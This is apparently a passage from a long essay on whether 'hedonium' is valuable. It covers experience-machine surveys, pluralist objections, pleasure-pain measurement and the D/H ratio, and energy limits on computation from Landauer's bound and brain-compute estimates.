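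Richard Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) makes a related objection to the Boris result. Boris would have far more fun in the machine, so people might recommend it even if they think reality matters too. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. He put it to 81 people online, and 73 of them chose reality. Of the other eight, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

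Rowland didn't give people the option of answering as a hedonist would, that it makes no difference. He replies that only one of the 73 said anything like that when explaining their choice, and that people who didn't care should have split about evenly. *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) describes a more serious criticism, the "freebie problem". If choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, even somebody who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, just in case. *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi, 2021) rejects the equal-pleasure argument for this reason. The result shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much. The amount matters for hedonium, because if contact with reality made a life 10% better, a millionfold advantage in pleasure would easily make up for losing it.

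The experiment closest to hedonium is by K. Inglis (2021), who asked participants about a world where every sentient being is plugged into a "universal pure pleasure machine". The machine produces a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of participants said this was a good future that we should want to achieve. In the abstract for a talk at the University of Hong Kong, Inglis argues that this is a better test of hedonism than Nozick's experience machine, which a non-hedonist could choose in order to pursue beauty or philosophy.

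That number is very low, and status quo bias probably can't explain all of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may also have imagined the machine as boring, although by stipulation nobody in it is bored, or may have been reacting to their idea of a heroin addict. This is also a single study, and its participants had to judge a pleasure they had never felt. Still, it is the best evidence there is on whether ordinary people would think a universe of bare pleasure was a good one, and it suggests they wouldn't.

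### Many values, and the loss of one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, has made perhaps the most sweeping case for goods other than pleasure. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) he recalls a talk by the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him he wouldn't take them, and Stock answered that they would be so much more fun that research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to try one. He wants the discoveries as well as the joy, and he doesn't think everything he values reduces to one thing.

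In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky takes this further by considering an AI that pursues almost the right goals. He argues that human values have many parts, some so important that losing just one of them would ruin the future. His main example is boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over. Minds with every human value except that one might find a single wonderful experience and replay it forever. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would be worth almost nothing, even though its makers got nearly everything right, and hedonium would leave out many more human values than that.

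Whether Yudkowsky is right depends on how values combine. Suppose there are five values, including pleasure, and an ordinary good future scores 10 on each. Hedonium scores 10 million on pleasure and zero on the other four. If we add the scores, the ordinary future gets 50 and hedonium gets 10 million, so a pluralist who adds would agree with the hedonist about what to build. If we multiply them, the ordinary future gets 100,000 and hedonium gets zero. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires something more like multiplication, or a ceiling on how much pleasure can contribute.

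A hedonist can also dispute the example by arguing that, for a mind that doesn't remember the last replay, every replay is as fresh as the first. The repetition would bother only someone looking at the whole history from outside. Pluralists may accept this and still think the history is worse. They then have to hold that a future can be worse without being worse for anybody in it, and some of them accept that.

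### Pummer's challenge to pluralists

The claim that several things are good doesn't settle how good a life is when it has a huge amount of one and hardly any of the rest. Pummer calls such lives lopsided and argues that they are a problem for pluralism. His main case, roughly the reverse of hedonium, is a life with no pleasure and a lot of pain, but enormous amounts of knowledge, friendship and satisfied desire. He finds it plausible that there is a finite limit to how good a life can be if it has no pleasure and at least a certain amount of pain, however much knowledge or anything else it contains. For anyone who doubts this, he offers a more extreme case, in which the person is in severe pain at every moment.

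Hedonism already implies this limit, because it holds that knowledge adds nothing in itself. Pluralists have to add the limit as a separate claim. Suppose they apply it only to lives with at least P of pain, and say that below P a life can get better without end. Then if two lives are exactly alike except that one contains P and the other slightly less, and both receive the same vast supply of knowledge, the life with less pain can become a million or a billion times better than the other. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity and finds it very hard to believe. Saying that P is vague may not help, because on one leading theory of vagueness there is still definitely a point at which the jump happens, even though it's indeterminate where.

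Pluralists could instead cap what knowledge and other goods besides pleasure can contribute to any life, happy or not. In Pummer's example, the cap is 1,000. Going from 5 units of these goods to 200 raises their contribution from 300 to 999, while going from 500 units to 20 million raises it only from 999.99 to 999.999. It seems odd that adding 195 units should matter so much more than adding nearly 20 million.

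Pummer suspects that problems like these will lead us back to a simple theory of well-being, quite possibly hedonism. He admits that similar arguments might support other simple theories, such as the view that only satisfied desires are good for us. He also doesn't work out what happens with other kinds of lopsidedness.

Hedonium is one of those other kinds, and much the same reasoning seems to apply to it. Pluralists who think it nearly worthless presumably believe that pleasure can add only a limited amount of value to a mind that has no knowledge, friendship or other such goods. If this limit disappears once a mind has a little knowledge, teaching one fact to a sufficiently ecstatic mind could make it enormously more valuable. If the limit applies to every life, making people with full and interesting lives a million times happier might hardly count as an improvement. Pluralists who accept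 neither of these conclusions have to say that enough pleasure alone is better than any human life.

The least bad option may be to calculate a life's value by multiplying its pleasure by its other goods. A little knowledge would then add a lot of value to a mind with enormous pleasure, for the same reason that widening a thousand-mile-long field by an inch adds about ten acres. This is still hypersensitivity by Pummer's standard, but it involves no sudden jump and is much easier to accept.

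Limiting how much each life can be worth also doesn't rule out hedonium. Suppose a hedonium mind is worth at most a thousandth of a good human life but uses a millionth of the energy over its lifetime. It could still be worth a thousand times more per joule, and a total utilitarian can make as many as the energy allows. Pluralists could avoid this by saying bare pleasure is worth nothing, but most of them think pleasure is good in itself. Otherwise they need to limit the total value of all bare pleasure in the universe, and then the value of one more blissful mind depends on how many others exist in distant galaxies.

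### Bliss that still responds to the world

Some people who care a great deal about pleasure don't want bare pleasure either. Pearce favours what he calls "gradients of bliss", moods that stay high but still change. Even their low points could be better than anything humans feel now. A mathematician with such moods would be delighted by a failed proof and more delighted by a correct one.

Pearce wants gradients of pleasure to keep the mind intelligent. He thinks intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, and that an electrode in the reward system destroys this ability by making everything equally rewarding. If touching a hot stove feels as good as not touching it, you have no felt reason to move your hand. He also expects natural selection to work against endless orgasm, which isn't about anything and so can't guide behaviour. Minds with gradients could look after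 themselves and the universe around them indefinitely.

People seem to find a change like the one Pearce proposes easier to accept than the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants said they would enter the machine, while 53% said they would take a pill that produces pleasant experiences without cutting them off from the world. The pill isn't quite what Pearce has in mind, since a mind with gradients of pleasure would still feel worse when things went worse. But the result suggests that losing touch with the world puts people off more than feeling extremely good does.

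But Pearce's reasons are mostly practical, and they don't show that hedonium would be worth less. He accepts that classical utilitarianism seems to require utilitronium in the end, and his proposal to divide the universe between the two is a compromise. Hedonium doesn't have to steer itself away from harm, so its pleasure doesn't need to carry information as long as someone else keeps it powered. Gradients would also reduce the total pleasure. The dips themselves might reduce it only slightly, since a mind whose mood moves evenly between 90 and 100 on some scale gets just 5% less pleasure than it would by staying at 100. Running the rest of the mind could reduce it far more, because perception, memory and planning use energy that could otherwise produce pleasure.

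Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, who studies consciousness at the Qualia Research Institute, has a proposal for wireheading that tries to solve a similar problem by a different method. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast, which comes from stimulants or exciting news; slow, which comes from opioids, massage or a hug; and spiritual, which relates to one's view of life as a whole. Trying to get a lot of any one kind tends to go wrong because tolerance sets in and coming down feels bad. Fast euphoria also reinforces whatever a person is doing at the time, so people on methamphetamine may repeat one pointless task for many hours.

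His solution is to redesign the reward system so that each kind of euphoria temporarily dulls itself and makes the next kind easier to reach. He imagines a couple who wake up full of energy and work hard, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax blissfully at night before the cycle starts again. They never feel bad, but they don't want to stay in any one state for too long. Shulman and Bostrom had listed satiety among the things a designer could remove. In effect, he puts it back without the unpleasant part. That would also answer Mathers's worry about minds that get stuck repeating one pleasure.

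Pearce and Gómez-Emilsson both want people to feel good all the time and still be able to learn and act. They differ over what makes the feeling change. In Pearce's scheme it changes with events, so it gives the person information about the world. In Gómez-Emilsson's it changes mainly in response to what the person has just been feeling. This keeps them active, but they couldn't learn from it alone that a bridge was unsafe. A workable mind would probably need both kinds of change. Gómez-Emilsson also worries more about competition. He fears that "pure replicators", agents that don't care how they or anyone else feels, will crowd out anyone who spends resources on feeling good, and he hopes that his wireheads could earn a living by discovering new states of mind and selling the knowledge.

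Nobody has built either kind of mind, and Gómez-Emilsson expects it to take billions of dollars of research before anything like the kind he describes is possible. Pluralists have an obvious reason to prefer these minds to hedonium, since people with such minds could still have friends and learn things, but they look wasteful to a hedonist who wants the most pleasure per joule.

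## Whether pain and pleasure can be counted, and whether they cost the same

A hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible from each joule also has to subtract any pain. If somebody builds hedonium, somebody might also build dolorium, which is matter optimised to produce pain. A little dolorium could cancel a lot of pleasure if pain takes little energy to produce. Shulman's 2012 post was mainly about this problem, and he thought pain and pleasure probably take the same amount of energy.

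### The claim that H = D

On Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman uses H for the hedons per joule that hedonium yields and D for the units of pain per joule that dolorium yields. He expects the two materials to swamp everything else, so the net pleasure of a colonised galaxy is roughly

**net pleasure = (energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)**

He expects by default that H = D. Whatever a mind needs in order to suffer, such as access to conscious reflection and links to memory and decision-making, it presumably also needs in order to enjoy itself, so neither should need more hardware than the other. If he's right, the galaxy will contain more pleasure than pain as long as it contains somewhat more hedonium than dolorium.

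The obvious objection is that the worst pains seem much worse than the best pleasures seem good. Few people would spend a minute in a fire for a minute of the greatest pleasure they have known. Shulman thinks evolution explains this, and he later gave a more detailed explanation with Bostrom. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing. No meal or mating affects reproduction as much per second, because starving takes weeks and a minute of mating produces very few offspring on average.

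Some made-up numbers illustrate how much more an animal could lose per second than gain. An animal that can expect four more surviving offspring loses all four if it spends ten seconds in a fire, or 0.4 offspring per second. If a ten-minute mating has a 5% chance of producing a surviving offspring, the animal gains about 0.00008 offspring per second. The loss per second is nearly 5,000 times the gain. If the strength of a feeling matches how hard the animal should try to get or avoid something, evolution would have favoured pains that are stronger per second than pleasures. A designer would not have to keep this imbalance, and could make pleasures as strong as the worst pains.

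One could dispute the biology, since a powerful man who fathers dozens of children gains more reproductively than an average man loses by dying. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who prioritises reducing suffering, considers this reply in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* and doesn't find it wholly convincing. He argues that fathering dozens of children takes continual effort, while a single death rules out all later matings.

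So the evolutionary argument is fairly good, but it only explains why our experience would be lopsided even if H = D. That makes our experience weak evidence that pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure, but it gives no positive reason to think the two take the same amount. For that, Shulman relies on symmetry, and Vinding complains that he doesn't justify it. Symmetry may be a reasonable starting point for someone who has no idea which takes fewer resources, though almost any real evidence should override it.

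### Reasons to think pain is cheaper

Gwern, a writer who commented under the post, questioned why we should expect as many pleasant mental states as painful ones, when far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Gwern also argued that pain is easy to cause by stimulating a nerve in the skin, while neuroscience seems to suggest that pleasure is hard to induce.

Shulman replied that these were the sort of evolutionary considerations he had already set aside. Damage, such as heat or severe pressure on one patch of skin, is often local and easy to detect, so evolution connected certain nerves to pain fairly directly. Good things are harder to identify, so the route to pleasure is less direct. Gwern answered that the point was about entropy and didn't depend on evolution. If pain goes with disordered states and pleasure with ordered ones, pleasure will always take more work to create and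 maintain. Shulman agreed that a well-functioning organism is more ordered than a damaged one, but said that evolution had attached pain to malfunction and a designer wouldn't have to do the same.

Shulman seems right about this, because the energy that matters is what the signal itself uses. A house can burn down in many more ways than it can stay standing, but that doesn't make a smoke alarm use less energy than a doorbell.

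Gwern's last reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that if an artificial mind has goals for the outside world and receives accurate information about it, satisfying that mind takes as much work as arranging the world to suit it. Pearce's mathematician, who needs an actual proof to be as delighted as possible, could therefore take a lot of work to make happy. Hedonium needs no information from outside, so producing its pleasure could still take little work.

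Animal brains seem to treat pleasure and pain differently. Adam Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, argues that they are two kinds of experience rather than two ends of one scale. Some patients with damage to parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, still feel pain but say it no longer bothers them. Other areas seem to generate pleasure. Shriver also cites a study in which people recorded their feelings for 56 days, while raters judged how good or bad each day's events would be for an average person. On days with similar numbers of good and bad events, people reported more negative feeling than positive.

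Shriver's most interesting evidence is about desire. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system still make the facial expressions of pleasure when they taste sugar water, but they no longer try to get it. In another experiment, former addicts preferred solutions containing traces of morphine to salt water, though they reported no extra pleasure. So pleasure and wanting can each occur without the other. But Shriver argues that suffering always includes a desire for it to stop. He concludes that suffering has a fixed disvalue while the value of pleasure varies, and that perhaps no number of tiny pleasures could justify causing intense suffering. He accepts that later findings could undermine this.

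Shulman could accept nearly all of this, because it describes brains that evolved. The point about desire might also apply to designed minds. If suffering has to include wanting it to stop, but pleasure doesn't have to include wanting it to continue, then dolorium needs machinery for wanting that hedonium can leave out. A unit of pain would then use more energy than a unit of pleasure, even if the pain also mattered more.

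### Fearons and pridons

Knutsson (2017), in his reply to Shulman, doubts that it means anything to compare amounts of pleasure and pain, as others in this debate do. He asks us to imagine somebody wondering whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. If a unit of fear is a "fearon" and a unit of pride is a "pridon", we can't say whether a joule produces more fearons than pridons, because nobody has said what counts as one of either. Building a fear machine and a pride machine wouldn't help, since we still wouldn't know how to count their output. Knutsson thinks "hedons per joule" has the same sort of problem until somebody says what a hedon is, though he doesn't claim that the analogy is exact.

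In a longer essay on measuring happiness and suffering, Knutsson explains that adding up pleasure and pain requires a scale like those for length or weight, on which "twice as much" makes sense and amounts from different individuals can be added. If Ben, Chloe and Diana each have one unit of happiness, and Ann's suffering is twice as great as the happiness of any one of them, the total is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. With only a ranking, we would know that Ann's suffering is greater than any one person's happiness, but not whether it is −2 or −10, so the total could be 1 or −7.

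The best-known candidate for a unit of pleasure or pain is the smallest difference that someone can perceive. The idea dates back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has developed it since. To find out how bad a headache is, you would count the perceptible steps between having it and feeling neutral. Tännsjö also counts differences that people notice only indirectly. If you can't tell experience A from B, or B from C, but C is noticeably worse than A, then B must lie between A and C.

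Knutsson raises several problems for this unit. Fish can't report what they notice, and it's even less clear what hypothetical hardware would have to do to produce one noticeable difference. Someone who notices more steps may just be better at telling feelings apart. If Adam can distinguish twenty levels between comfort and a stubbed toe, and Bob can distinguish ten, then by this measure a stubbed toe hurts Adam twice as much as it hurts Bob. Tännsjö accepts such results because he thinks people with greater sensibility have more at stake.

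Counting noticeable differences is harder to accept as a measure for designed minds. To maximise the count, an engineer could build a mind that notices a billion steps of intensity within a mild itch. By this measure it would suffer more than any burn victim, but Knutsson suspects that some of us would call this cheating.

A brain scanner wouldn't solve the problem either. Somebody would first have to decide, for example, which brain processes amount to twice as much suffering in one brain as happiness in another. Researchers could then use the scanner to apply that standard consistently.

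A related worry is that pleasures and pains are too varied to share a scale. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen answers this with the philosopher Shelly Kagan's comparison to loudness. A symphony, rain and birdsong sound nothing alike, but they all have a volume. Likewise, the taste of ice cream and the excitement of a detective story could both fall on a scale from painful to pleasant. Moen points out that someone eating bread might move along this scale, enjoying the first four slices, feeling neutral about the next two and finding it painful to go on past the seventh.

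That makes it plausible that pleasures and pains can be ranked around a common neutral point, but it doesn't give us a unit for measuring them. With sound, we can at least measure the energy in the wave, though a sound with ten times the energy seems only about twice as loud to most listeners. Pleasure has no obvious equivalent of the wave. We can't measure pleasure by the energy a mind uses, because we're trying to find out how much pleasure a given amount of energy produces.

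Knutsson also warns against confusing intensity with amount. H and D are rates, like miles per hour, and the hardware with the highest H might not produce any intense pleasure. It could concentrate its hedons in one ecstatic mind or spread them across a thousand mildly contented ones, and nobody knows which would give the larger total. The argument about fires and matings concerns intensity, so it is only indirect evidence about whether H = D. Pain could possibly become far more intense than pleasure even if a unit of each takes the same resources to produce.

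### Letting choices set the unit

Shulman suggests several ways to measure pleasure and pain, including the choices that agents make and the number of neurons, or their equivalents, involved. Counting neurons has the same problem as the brain scanner. Choices are more promising. Suppose one minute in a warm bath is one hedon. If you would only just accept a dental injection in return for 30 minutes in the bath, the injection contains 30 units of pain. Derek Parfit, whom Knutsson quotes, held a similar view, on which a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose both rather than neither. As Shriver notes, people make these trade-offs all the time, for instance when they decide that a party is worth tomorrow's hangover.

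This would answer the complaint that "hedons per joule" is meaningless. But it would make H and D depend partly on values, though they were meant to answer an engineering question.

People also differ widely in how much pleasure they would want in exchange for a given pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* reports an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45% said they wouldn't endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. For them, the pain has no finite size when measured by the pleasure needed to make up for it.

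*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study in which Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it, and no one would have pressed it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the button would instead give a minute of pleasure to each of several people, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough. The sample is tiny, and the answers probably reflect a reluctance to hurt strangers as well as a view about how bad pain is. But some of the nine experiments by Caviola and colleagues, which had 5,776 participants in total, asked only how good a population was. Participants thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall.

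Two people could agree that three minutes of bliss make up for one minute of agony, but disagree about why. One could say that a minute of agony contains three times as many units as a minute of bliss. The other could say that it contains the same number, but that pain matters three times as much. If choices define the unit, the second person can't state their view, because any extra weight they give to pain counts as more units of pain. Anyone with a stable exchange rate then looks like a classical utilitarian, who weighs units of pleasure and pain equally.

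The philosopher Johan Gustafsson runs into this problem in a draft paper against negative utilitarianism, the family of views that prioritise reducing suffering over creating happiness. He argues that tiny pleasures as intense as a pinprick must be able to make up for pinpricks, or they wouldn't really be as intense. Vinding replies that this begs the question, because a negative utilitarian could equally say that a pain isn't genuine if pleasure can make up for it.

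It's also unclear who would do the choosing. A mind made of dolorium might accept any trade to end its experience, and one made of hedonium might accept any trade to prolong its own, but neither has felt what the other feels. A human referee could choose on their behalf, but wouldn't have felt either state. If choices define the unit, we can therefore say whether H = D only relative to a particular referee.

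### The view that nobody needs hedonium

Vinding thinks the evolutionary argument also misses why many people give priority to suffering, since they aren't necessarily comparing intense pains with weak pleasures. He quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who has the same intuition even when the pleasure is clearly more intense than the pain.

According to Vinding, suffering is a problem for whoever is going through it and is urgent to relieve, while a missing pleasure is a problem only if somebody feels the lack of it. Leaving an empty planet empty therefore harms no one, because nobody is there to feel the lack of bliss. He finds it plausible that being completely undisturbed is as good as experience can get, which is close to the Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. If so, what we call pleasure would be relief from needs and cravings.

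If this is right, even an asteroid's worth of hedonium would have no value, because at best it would be a mind with nothing bothering it, which is no better than a rock. Making even a pebble's worth of dolorium would still be a disaster.

Shriver thinks the neuroscience refutes the Epicurean idea that pleasure is the absence of pain, since different brain areas are responsible for the two. That is a problem for a theory about what pleasure is, but Vinding's main claim is about value, which anatomy can't settle. A better objection comes from pleasures that don't seem to meet any need. Moen points out that you can be pleasantly surprised before you have had time to form a desire. Someone who is perfectly content on a walk may smell lilac and feel better still. Vinding could say that the walker was slightly restless all along, but it's hard to see any evidence for this apart from the theory.

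Introspection doesn't settle it either. The meditator Roger Thisdell says he has experienced many kinds of intense bliss, but he denies that pleasure exists as a positive. Most people would probably report the opposite. Participants in the experiments by Caviola and colleagues also thought that creating new happy people was good.

Shulman suspects that someone who had felt the extremes of both pain and pleasure would be less inclined to give priority to pain. In reply, the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that we haven't felt the worst suffering either, so our ignorance could make us underrate pain as well as pleasure. Vinding adds that we may have biases in favour of pleasure, such as a drive to go on existing almost no matter what, or a habit of putting everything on a scale with positive and negative numbers. These suggestions are speculative, as is the claim that evolution has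 distorted our values.

He also objects to Shulman's remark that great pains combined with much more intense pleasures could be "satisfying on balance". A being in agony may insist that nothing could compensate for it. If the compensating pleasure goes to somebody else, it's unclear who would find the combination satisfying.

Both sides have to accept some unappealing conclusions. Gustafsson's main example is a choice between two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person is tortured for a century while everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. With enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so a negative utilitarian who adds up suffering has to choose the torture. Vinding replies that many negative utilitarians would deny that any number of pinpricks could be as bad as torture.

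He then raises a problem for classical utilitarians too. They must choose between two worlds. In the first, everyone has a century of neutral experience. In the second, one person has a century of torture, while everybody else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. If there are enough people, the tiny pleasures together outweigh the one person's torture, so the second world is better on the classical view. That world is much like a universe with almost equal amounts of hedonium and dolorium, so anyone who thinks a slight surplus of hedonium is enough to make such a universe good should be willing to choose the second world.

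### A hundred parts to one

Now suppose that a civilisation spends 100 parts of its energy on hedonium for every part it spends on dolorium. Let w be the moral weight of a unit of pain relative to a unit of pleasure. If we set H to 1, the value of the whole is

**100 − w × (D/H)**

The total is positive if w × (D/H) is less than 100.

| D/H | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 90 | 0 |
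| 5 | 95 | 50 | −400 |
| 20 | 80 | −100 | −1,900 |
| 200 | −100 | −1,900 | −19,900 |

Shulman assumes that H = D, which corresponds to the top row, where the total stays positive until pain matters 100 times as much as pleasure. If no amount of pleasure can make up for extreme suffering, w has no finite value, and even a ratio of a billion to one wouldn't make the total positive.

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* uses a similar pair of numbers for the long-term future. The N-ratio is the amount of good someone thinks is needed to make up for a unit of bad, and the E-ratio is the amount of bad they expect per unit of good. The future is worth having if the product of the two is less than 1. Here the N-ratio is w and the E-ratio is D/H divided by 100.

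The total of −100 appears twice in the table, once for someone who thinks pain takes a twentieth of the resources pleasure does and matters ten times as much, and once for someone who thinks it takes a two-hundredth of the resources and matters equally. Shulman proposed using the trade-offs people would make between hedonium and dolorium to distinguish traditional utilitarians from those who give extra weight to pain. As Knutsson objects, those trade-offs don't show whether two people disagree about ethics or about engineering.

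If you are unsure about D/H, the future can look terrible or good depending on whether you hold H or D fixed. Say that pain and pleasure matter equally, and you think there's a 90% chance that D/H is 1 and a 10% chance that it's 2,000. If you hold H at 1 in both cases, the expected total is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × (100 − 2,000), or about −101. If you hold D at 1 instead, H falls to 1/2,000 in the unlikely case, and the expected total is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × (0.05 − 1), or about +89. The probabilities and ratios are the same in both calculations. To know which one to trust, you would need a unit that means the same thing whether D/H is 1 or 2,000, and Knutsson says nobody has provided one.

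### Threats to make dolorium

Hedonic Treader, in the comments on Reflective Disequilibrium, suggested that extortion could give someone a reason to make dolorium. If a powerful group wants to fill its territory with hedonium, a rival can threaten to make dolorium unless the group hands over some of its resources. The threat works only on people who care about pain wherever it occurs, so the futures with the most hedonium may also have the most dolorium.

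Shulman asked whether threats to make dolorium would be any more common than promises of extreme pleasure, since a rival could also offer to make hedonium in exchange for resources. One difference is that the rival has to use resources to keep a promise that works, but uses them on a threat only if it fails and the rival carries it out. That makes threats attractive to anyone who expects them to succeed. But a threat that succeeds produces no dolorium, so there could be many threats and still little dolorium.

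Whether a group should give in to a threat to make dolorium depends partly on the same product, w × (D/H). Suppose a rival demands ten parts of the energy meant for hedonium and threatens to make one part of dolorium if refused. A group that puts the product at 1 would lose ten times as much by giving in as by refusing. A group that puts it at 50 would lose only a fifth as much by giving in, at least until other rivals heard about it and made similar threats. The people who care most about preventing dolorium are therefore the easiest to extort with it, and they have the most to gain from convincing everyone in advance that they will never give in.

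## How much computation a joule can buy

Hedonium and dolorium would run on the same kinds of hardware, so physics limits both in the same way. If a program could feel pleasure, hedonium's advantage over a brain would depend on two factors, and hardware determines one of them, the number of operations per joule. Estimates of the gain from better hardware range from none to a factor of many millions. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much computing a brain does, and some comes from differences in what counts as an operation.

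### The Landauer limit

A computer erases a bit when it resets a memory cell to zero and keeps no record of what was there. The reset cuts the cell's possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy, a measure of how many states a system might be in. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell lost. A computer in steady use must therefore give off heat.

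How much heat depends on the temperature of the surroundings. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. It takes more energy to push a given amount of entropy into a warm room than into a cold one. Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

**least heat per bit erased = kT ln 2**

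Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, a warm room, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, the limit is a hundredth of that, so a joule is enough for a hundred times as many.

Refrigerating the computer doesn't save energy. Each erasure gives off a tenth as much heat at 30 K as at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator needs nine times that amount of energy to pump the heat out into a room at 300 K, so the total is the same as running the computer at 300 K. To save energy, the computer has to shed its heat somewhere naturally cold, and that takes a large radiating surface. A surface at 30 K radiates a ten-thousandth as much power per square metre as one at 300 K. A shell that radiated the Sun's whole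 output at 30 K would have to be nearly six times as far from the Sun as Neptune is.

The limit applies to each bit erased, and a single operation usually erases many. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a computer erases about n bits when it adds two n-bit numbers and keeps only the sum. By the same reasoning, an operation that turns two 32-bit numbers into one erases about 32 bits. Ordinary circuits erase far more because they build the operation from hundreds or thousands of simple gates, most of which discard information.

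Useful computation also tends, by its nature, to discard a lot of information. Riedel gives the example of a rock flying towards your head. Trillions of photons bounce off it towards your eyes, and your brain has to reduce them to a choice between dodging left and dodging right.

### Bostrom's two estimates

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates a lower bound on the number of lives lost by delaying the colonisation of space. It uses Robert Bradbury's estimate that advanced nanotechnology could get 10⁴² operations per second out of one star, and puts the human brain at roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. On those figures, a star could run 10²⁵ minds. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, so each century of delay would lose about 10³⁸ lives.

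On pages 122–3 of *Superintelligence* he made a more ambitious estimate. He imagined a civilisation that surrounds each star with solar collectors and uses the power to run computers close to the Landauer limit. He assumed that these computers perform 10⁴⁷ operations per second per star and that a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular brain, needs 10¹⁸, so each star could support 10²⁹ minds at once. With about 10²⁰ stars within reach, each shining for around 10¹⁸ seconds, the total is 10⁸⁵ operations. A hundred-year life takes roughly 10²⁷ operations, so the total is enough for 10⁵⁸ lives. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, gives the same two totals.

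Bostrom doesn't convert either estimate into watts per mind, but we can do so by dividing the Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, by the number of minds:

- **2003:** 3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁵ = 38 watts per mind
- **2014:** 3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁹ = 0.0038 watts per mind, or about 4 milliwatts

By this arithmetic, the minds in the 2003 estimate are slightly less efficient than a 20-watt brain, while those in the 2014 estimate are about 5,000 times more efficient. In the later estimate, Bostrom assumed that hardware would be 100,000 times more efficient and that each mind would need ten times as much computation.

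The 10²⁹ minds around one star are about 10¹⁹ times as many as the eight billion people alive now. Most of that increase comes from capturing more energy, since the Sun could power 2.5 × 10¹⁵ times as many ordinary brains as exist now. The remaining factor of 5,000 comes from greater efficiency. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also estimates that an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, which is 10¹⁵ times fewer than his digital minds. Each digital mind uses more power than a brain does, but the digital population is larger because it uses far more of the starlight.

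The figure of 5,000 also depends on what counts as an operation. The 2014 hardware uses 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation, which at 300 K is enough to erase only 1.3 bits. That is just enough if an operation is a single bit flip. But people usually estimate the brain's computing in arithmetic operations on whole numbers or decimals, each of which erases many bits. If each of the emulation's 10¹⁸ operations erased 1,000 bits at 300 K, one mind would use 2.9 watts, making it only about seven times as efficient as a brain. Colder hardware could recover some of the lost efficiency. The 2003 estimate doesn't have this problem, because its hardware uses over 100,000 times the Landauer limit per operation.

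### How much a brain computes

The most thorough estimate of the brain's computing power is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), published by Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in something like scientific notation.

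Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates that model the brain's mechanisms. Somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and modelling each one might take 1 to 100 operations. This suggests a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match what a brain can do, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He gives less weight to estimates that scale up from a part of the visual system that computers can already approximate, because that part may not be typical of the whole brain.

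He also uses the Landauer limit as a ceiling. A brain that uses 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, which he rounds to 10²². Riedel finds this ceiling very convincing and thinks it very unlikely that a computer would need more than one floating-point operation to reproduce whatever the brain does with each erasure. The physicist Jared Kaplan thinks the ceiling is useful but loose. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, he compares it to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

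The brain uses 20 watts, however many operations it performs per second. If that number is low, the brain uses more energy on each operation, and it is easier for hedonium to be more energy-efficient.

Nvidia rates its B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers for roughly 1,000 watts, which comes to 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. The table shows how much power one mind would use on this chip and on three kinds of hypothetical hardware, calculated from the numbers above.

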